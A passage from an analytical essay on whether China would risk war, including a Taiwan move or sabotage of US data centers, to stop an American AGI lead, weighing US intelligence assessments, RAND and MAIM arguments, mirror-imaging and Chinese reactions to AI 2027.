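The specialists in London also expected caution. They considered the sudden invasion in the 2032 scenario atypical of Chinese decision-making. They thought Beijing would probably start with a blockade, then launch missile and air strikes, and invade only if necessary, and that it might pause between steps to see whether Taiwan would give in. Boyd and colleagues assume in all three scenarios that Chinese leaders think a large conventional war with the United States could stay non-nuclear, which makes war easier to imagine. Leaders who doubted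 this would have a strong reason to stop at a blockade, and perhaps not to begin one.

### What do US intelligence and specialists say about Beijing's plans?

In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". It added that the leaders have no fixed timeline for unification, though they publicly say they need it to achieve "national rejuvenation" by 2049. The agencies expected Beijing to keep working in 2026 toward the conditions for unification without a war. They also wrote that Chinese officials recognize an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

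The assessment lists several things Beijing would consider before using force, including the readiness of its military, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would fight, but AI is not among them. The agencies discuss AI in a separate chapter on technology, where they write that the American lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. They describe China as competing in response, by trying to rely less on the United States for chips and AI and aiming to become the world leader in AI by 2030.

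This evidence is useful but limited. The list of factors is not meant to be complete, and the assessment deals mainly with the coming year, while most AI scenarios are set when AGI is much closer. The public version also did not explain in detail the reasoning behind its judgment on Taiwan, as The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes. The agencies also say that China could use force if it saw a critical threat to its core interests, and an American AI project might one day be such a threat.

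A passage on missile defense is more revealing because it concerns a technology that might weaken China's nuclear deterrent. The agencies think Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, would make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. They expect China to respond by raising the issue in arms control talks and by improving its missiles and anti-satellite weapons. They do not predict a preventive attack on the shield, but Golden Dome is less frightening than superintelligence, and China has years to prepare for it.

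Some specialists think the judgment on Taiwan is too relaxed. China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that it was faulty, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated China's strategy toward the island. The Pentagon reported in late 2025 that China was building up its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to the Taipei Times (2026). But a country can prepare to win a war by a certain date without planning to start one then. The former CIA director William Burns had made a similar point when he said that Xi had told the army to be ready by 2027, though many people took this as a date for an invasion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) observes that the new judgment contradicts that interpretation. Neither side of this dispute depends on a view about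 AI.

In her introduction to the study by Greitens and colleagues, Bonnie Glaser suggests that Xi might act despite expecting terrible losses if, for example, Taiwan took a step toward permanent separation from China, especially if he thought Washington supported it. She does not mention an American lead in AI.

The London workshop offers the nearest thing to specialist support for AI as a motive, but that support is weak. The participants hardly discussed how losing the technology race would affect China's decisions in the short term. Boyd and colleagues still consider it logical to expect some effect on Chinese confidence, since the Chinese military believes that falling behind in earlier technologies left it weak. The workshop could not test this, because its subject was how deterrence might fail and all three scenarios therefore had to end in a Chinese attack. China attacks whether the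 United States leads in technology, China leads, or neither has a clear advantage.

### Why might AI still raise the danger?

Unlike a strike on American data centers, a move on Taiwan could bring Beijing something it already wants, so slowing American AI would not have to justify the whole risk of war. Suppose Chinese leaders put the benefits of taking Taiwan at 50, on an arbitrary scale, and the expected losses at 53, so they wait. If slowing American AI were worth another 5, they would attack. If they put the losses at 80, the same 5 would not change their decision. An American AI lead is therefore most likely to cause an attack if China is already close to attacking for other reasons.

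Timing could make this worse, because American dependence on Taiwan should decline as TSMC builds more fabs in Arizona. A Chinese government that wanted to use the chip supply against the United States might feel it had to act soon. The specialists in London thought China's chances of a successful invasion might peak around 2030, although an attempt would be very risky even then. If Chinese leaders also expected AI to give the United States much better weapons in the 2030s, all three trends would favor an earlier war. Copeland considers this kind of decline dangerous, and Chinese leaders could expect it without believing in superintelligence.

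Chinese leaders could also misjudge the trends. Boyd and colleagues point out that information about a rival's research is always incomplete, and that officials under pressure to report good news may mislead their leaders about China's own progress. Leaders who learned late that their AI programs were failing might panic.

An American AI lead could also make a move on Taiwan less likely. The U.S. Intelligence Community thinks China is willing to reduce tensions with Washington when this gives it time to strengthen its position. A government that expects its prospects to improve would behave this way. Waiting would also make Taiwan less important to the American economy, which might make the United States less willing to defend it. And if American leaders came to see AI as the key to national power, they would have a stronger reason to fight for the island that makes their chips. The more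 China stood to gain from cutting off those chips, the more likely it would be to face the United States in the war. In the example above, a small increase in China's expected losses would cancel the extra benefit of 5.

A war could also start over something else and then become a war about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that leaders in Washington or Beijing might realize the importance of AGI while their forces were already fighting. They might then attack each other's fabs and data centers, and assassinations might follow. In peacetime, a Chinese leader could not bomb an American data center without starting a war with a nuclear power. If the two countries were already at war over Taiwan, the prospect of starting a war would no longer deter him, though he would still have to fear nuclear escalation.

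## Is China's willingness to take these risks argued or asserted?

Western works on the AI race explain at length why Chinese leaders would want to stop an American AGI project. They offer much less evidence that those leaders would risk war to do it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mostly assert that willingness, while Pavel and colleagues write it into one of their RAND scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues depict China stealing and hacking but never going to war over AI. Burdette and Demelash examine the question most carefully and think war is unlikely.

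### The works side by side

An author who argues that China would take these risks needs some reason to think its leaders would accept the danger, such as their past behavior, military doctrine or statements. A reason for them to fear the United States is not enough, because governments often wait even when they are afraid.

| Work | What Beijing believes | What Beijing does | Evidence for the belief | Evidence for the willingness | Chinese sources on leaders' views | Milder options |
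|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | An intelligence explosion has begun, and China is losing | Steals a model, hacks, seeks a treaty, considers war | Spies' reports within the story | The authors' judgment, informed by exercises | The story's officials are fictional | Theft, pooling compute, a treaty |
| MAIM | A rival's superintelligence threatens its survival | Sabotages the project | Experts' views of the technology | Any state's interest in survival; precedents from other countries | None for the claim that Chinese analysts see the danger | Espionage, covert sabotage, inspections |
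| RAND's preventive-attack study | Left open; an attack requires belief that AGI is decisive | Might attack, but war is unlikely | Treated as a condition | Theory of preventive war | None among the nine references in the IDEAS database | Compares several preventive strategies |
| RAND's eight futures | In one future, that decline will be permanent | Takes radical action, perhaps over Taiwan | Stipulated | Japan in 1941, Iraq in 2003, Stuxnet | The 26 interviews were mostly with AI experts | Competition or a treaty, in other futures |
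| RAND's Day After AGI games | Whatever the designers write | Whatever the designers write | Stipulated | Stipulated | No player represents China | Players choose only American responses |
| Model of attacks on compute | The United States is close to superintelligence and would use it against China | Strikes, if it also accepts the risk of retaliation | Treated as a condition | Treated as a condition | None quoted | Theft, cyberattacks, mineral export limits, a deal |

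Hendrycks and colleagues make the boldest claim, writing that "China would not sit idle" if the United States raced for superintelligence. They extend the claim to every country in their abstract, which defines MAIM as a regime in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals," using the present tense as if this already happens when it is a forecast.

The important assertion in *AI 2027* is that China's leadership comes to take AGI seriously. The chapter on mid-2026 opens with the statement that "the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] is starting to feel the AGI." Until then, the General Secretary has favored manufacturing and wanted to avoid what he sees as America's post-industrial decadence. *AI 2027* doesn't explain which evidence changed his mind or why he believed the hawks who urged him to join the race, so it is little help in judging whether Xi Jinping would change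 his.

The researcher who modeled attacks on compute leaves China's reaction more open. Under pressure, Beijing might ask for a deal, listen to advisers who think AI is important but no more dangerous than hypersonic missiles, or panic after a spy reported a secret American program to build superweapons. The researcher expects the choice to depend on how seriously China's leaders take superintelligence and how much restraint Washington has shown in using its technological lead abroad. These conditions are sensible, but the model includes no estimate of how likely any of them is.

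Burdette and Demelash draw on general theory. The IDEAS database lists nine works among their references, including James Fearon's article on the causes of war and a study by Jessica Weeks of how autocracies show resolve. None of the nine is mainly about China. But IDEAS omits sources it does not index, such as most government documents, so the study may still cite Chinese sources.

The historical cases in these works provide little evidence of how China behaves in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues use Stuxnet, Bertrand Russell's proposal to threaten the Soviet Union, and American plans in the 1960s to attack China's nuclear program. Pavel and colleagues rely on Japan, Iraq and Iran. A better case for Chinese boldness would start in 1950, when China fought the United States in Korea despite having no nuclear weapons of its own. It might also include 1969, when Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet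 troops on a disputed border island. Those decisions show that Chinese leaders have sometimes fought stronger nuclear powers, but both were about nearby territory.

### Exchanging the countries

Mirror-imaging, or expecting foreign leaders to think like one's own, can lead analysts to underestimate a rival's willingness to take risks as well as overestimate it. In September 1962, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the risk seemed greater than Moscow would accept, but the first missiles had already arrived.

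A simple way to check for mirror-imaging is to swap the countries. Suppose an author writes that China will sabotage American data centers because no great power can tolerate a rival's dominance. The same reasoning would apply equally to the United States sabotaging Chinese data centers, so it isn't based on anything specific to China.

An argument that reads the same after the two countries are swapped may still make a correct prediction, but it has ignored differences that should affect the decision, including the size of their nuclear arsenals, their ability to strike across the Pacific and the Party's fear of losing power at home. An argument that does change isn't necessarily sound, because the change may rest on a stereotype, such as one about Chinese patience.

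The MAIM argument is deliberately about any state, and Delaney acknowledges that the roles of China and the United States could be swapped. He also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which he considers somewhat accurate for China. He bases his 60 percent estimate for an effective Chinese attack on a strategic logic that seems strong to him. His reasons for doubt are more specific. Missile strikes on civilian AI projects would require a radical change in Chinese foreign and military policy, which might not come in time, and he thinks an attack might be psychologically and institutionally difficult to start.

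In the August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, the White House worries about nuclear deterrence, cyberwarfare and propaganda, and "China comes to many of the same conclusions." That is nearly a textbook case of mirror-imaging, but it could also be a reasonable forecast, since two governments looking at the same evidence may well agree. Much of the Chinese plot would still work if the two countries switched places. If America had a tenth of the world's compute, it might also steal a model and ask for a treaty. One difference is that only the United States, which is ahead, asks its military for a plan to strike data centers.

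Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the symmetry a formal assumption in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their RAND model, each country chooses whether to speed up its AGI program at the expense of safety. The model treats the two countries as interchangeable, with the same information and the same perceptions of the benefits and risks. Whichever country gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*.

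Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, because the second country also benefits as AGI spreads. In a MAIM scenario, *B* would be terrible. This matters because a country's reason to race depends on the gap between *A* and *B*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speeding up raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent and lowers its payoff by 5 units.

| How a country values the race | *A* | *B* | Expected gain from speeding up | Cost | Choice |
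|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming second means subjugation | 20 | −80 | 25 | 5 | Speed up |
| Coming second still brings benefits | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | Normal pace |

Many of the American writers are in the first row. If Chinese leaders are in the second, a model that gives both countries the same values will make China look more desperate than it is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences between countries, and they aim to explain incentives, not predict Beijing's behavior. Payoffs matter just as much in RAND's model of sabotage, where cooperation may become possible once the last version adds the accumulating dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI.

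Burdette and Demelash also write about states in general, but their study is more convincing. It identifies four variables that a reader can assess separately for each country, and doesn't claim that a trailing country will attack. The assessments for China and the United States may differ.

Pavel and colleagues' war scenario would change most if China and the United States switched roles. In it, China is under American chip controls, claims Taiwan and fears losing control of its own population. These details make the motive more convincing, but the evidence that a country would act on it comes from elsewhere. The compute model has a similar imbalance. It is quite specific about what China could destroy, but its account of motives is meant to apply to any country that is behind.

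The critics' arguments can also apply equally to China and the United States. Mazarr's view that the basic threat in MAIM "just isn't credible" depends on the limits of both countries' non-nuclear forces. It wouldn't rule out a smaller attack by a Chinese leadership more reckless than he expects.

### In defense of the general argument

An author could reply that the argument does not need to be about China in particular. Structural theories explain wars by states' positions, such as decline relative to a rival, and give little weight to their leaders' character. If any government in China's position would attack, the author does not need to study Chinese politics.

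But governments under similar pressure have behaved differently. Japan attacked the United States in 1941. The United States did not bomb the Soviet Union to prevent a Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union decided against striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969. Structural pressure can explain why all of these governments considered war, but not why only Japan chose it. For AI, the deciding factor might be how China's leaders judge the risk of nuclear retaliation or whether they hope for a treaty, and establishing either would require evidence about China.

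Another defense is that prudent planners prepare for what a rival can do, since intentions are hard to know and can change quickly. This is a good argument for cheap precautions. Suppose a Chinese attack would cost the United States $1 trillion, and spreading out data centers would halve that loss. Even if the chance of an attack were 2 percent, the precaution would be worth up to $10 billion. The same reasoning supports Frelinger and Mueller's call for a more resilient AI industry.

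The same argument does not justify every policy. If Washington gave up an important AI project because it expected a Chinese missile strike, it would lose much more, and whether the decision was justified would depend heavily on how likely the strike was. Assuming that China would never attack, ignoring the warnings and pushing ahead as fast as possible would be just as risky. For decisions like these, planners need at least a rough estimate of China's willingness to attack.

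The best evidence is secret. The Party does not publish the minutes of its top leaders' discussions about war, so American authors cannot quote them, but that is a reason to make less confident predictions. Some useful material is public, including leaders' speeches, government plans and textbooks from Chinese military academies. These sources are probably better evidence of what the leaders believe about AI than of what they would risk.

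### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI to be decisive?

Even bold Chinese leaders would have little reason to risk a major war over AI unless they expected an American lead to be decisive. In the earlier illustrative calculation, leaders who saw a 50 percent chance of a decisive American advantage should accept up to a 5 percent risk of war. With a 5 percent chance, the limit would fall to 0.5 percent.

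Delaney's estimate is similarly sensitive. His 42 percent chance of Chinese attacks that seriously delay American AI depends on a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly to end Chinese power. Lowering that 70 percent to 30 percent, while keeping his view of China's willingness, would reduce the estimate to 18 percent.

Chinese leaders have given plenty of evidence that they consider AI important. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for mobilizing national resources to develop it and for a strong focus on applications. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its AI Plus initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. They set targets of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and similar applications by 2027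 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

This looks more like a plan to use AI throughout the economy than a race to build one decisive system, though a country can do both. In an April 2023 statement, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The broader meaning would cover an ordinary chatbot, so the statement is ambiguous evidence that Chinese leaders are interested in AGI.

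Some Chinese business leaders are much clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. So these ideas are familiar in China. But executives also use ambitious goals to attract investors and engineers, and neither man decides whether China goes to war.

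Specialists disagree about what the Chinese government wants. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a blog post from April 2025, cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argued in November 2024 that there was no substantive proof that China was racing to AGI. The post also describes an April 2025 debate on ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy. The debate favored the skeptics, who argued that private companies led most of the development while officials focused on practical uses. ChinaTalk warned that this was the situation in early 2025 and might change.

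William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University take China's interest in AGI more seriously. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), they describe state-backed efforts to reach general intelligence by embedding AI in a real city, so that it can learn from the physical and social world. They think a focus on applications may be a different route to AGI, and that Americans who look only for giant language models could miss it.

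Even if Hannas and colleagues are right, a China pursuing AGI by another route may be less alarmed by American progress. Delaney makes a related point about Chinese skepticism toward large language models. China might keep working on new designs that need less compute, then find that the American approach had succeeded. That would make an early attack less likely, because China's leaders would not see the danger until it was too late to do much about it.

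Delaney still expects Chinese spies to follow American progress closely, so China's beliefs should be roughly accurate. But spies can report that an AI writes excellent code much more easily than they can predict how it will affect the military balance in three years.

The speed of progress matters too, because very fast progress may take Beijing by surprise and very slow progress may never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney expects a pace in between, which would give China months or years to notice and respond. American policy could also change Beijing's thinking. The researcher behind the compute model expects that if Washington brings AI companies into military projects, Beijing will find it harder to believe that robots and factories matter most.

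The available evidence suggests that China's leaders want to be strong in AI and consider it strategically important, but it does not show that they expect whichever country reaches AGI first to dominate the world. This judgment rests only on public statements and specialists' interpretations, most from 2025 or earlier, and leaders who feared that outcome might not say so.

### How did Chinese readers respond to *AI 2027*?

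Chinese reactions to *AI 2027* give a little evidence of how people outside the government receive the idea of a decisive race. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, most from the first few days after the scenario appeared in April 2025. They include a news article, an online discussion, two videos and several blog posts.

Four of the nine items left out the rivalry with the United States. The most prominent was an article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, which gave a timeline of the scenario with every reference to China removed. One of the videos, a Chinese-subtitled excerpt from an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopped before the section on the race with China. The other five mentioned the race, though sometimes only briefly. A post that called the scenario science fiction was among the most faithful, covering the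 stolen models and Taiwan, but it had only 24 views two weeks later.

The discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, reached far more people, with more than 155,000 views. Some participants took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before. Others called it semi-science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Many objected to China's role as the antagonist, and a few wanted Beijing to be more hawkish toward the United States or to take Taiwan.

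People who see the forecast as American propaganda are unlikely to conclude from it that China must attack a data center. But a Chinese official might become more afraid after reading the slowdown ending as a plan to overthrow the Party. The comments can't show which reading is more common in the government, since nobody knows whether any officials commented.

The blog post suggests watching censorship for signs that Beijing has come to see AGI as a critical security issue. Beijing might then block foreign forecasts more consistently, keep discussion closer to an approved line and issue official messages about its own ambitions. In April 2025, the *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China without special software, even though its story includes a coup against the Party. This might mean that officials did not consider the AGI race a priority.

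But the post also gives a simpler explanation. Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilize large numbers of people, and most of the coverage had a tiny audience. The missing passages are also hard to interpret, because the writers may have censored themselves, or an editor or official may have removed the material. Nine items from one month are too few to show what the leadership thinks, though repeating the survey every year might reveal a change.

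### What can be learned from 2026?

American developers announced large advances in 2026, including in the automation of AI research, where Hendrycks has proposed drawing a line. Anthropic reported in September that its AI, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work, so it was well short of thousands of AIs doing research without human help. But Chinese leaders who feared an intelligence explosion would have had more reason to worry than a year earlier.

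That same month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The American side called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The broader name fits the view that Beijing is less focused on superintelligence, but diplomats may have chosen it for other reasons.

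The agreement is modest evidence that China prefers talking to attacking, at least for now. It resembles the Chinese requests for arms control in *AI 2027*, except that Washington turns those down. But a government that wanted time to catch up, or one that was preparing sabotage and hoped to avoid suspicion, might also agree to talks. China gives up little by talking, so the agreement reveals less about its intentions than accepting inspections of its data centers would.

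The absence of a publicly known Chinese attack would be weak evidence that China is unwilling to attack. Successful sabotage might look like a software error, and a company or government that discovered it might keep it secret. Chinese leaders might also be willing to attack but hold off because they do not believe the United States is close to a decisive lead, or because they think an attack would fail.

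Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Chinese leaders would be willing to sabotage an American project if they thought it necessary. If they are willing, there is a 10 percent chance that they would do it in 2026, and if they did, a 30 percent chance that the public would find out. The chance of publicly known sabotage that year, if they are willing, is therefore only 3 percent. If the year passes without any, the observer should lower the 50 percent estimate to about 49 percent.

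A lack of threats would be a little more informative, because a threat cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. If MAIM already described relations between the two countries, China would have reason to tell the United States which AI projects it would not tolerate. But it might prefer to do that privately, since a public threat would be embarrassing to withdraw. The Global Times's hostile reply to the CNAS report warned against bombing China, but it did not threaten to bomb the United States for building a better AI.
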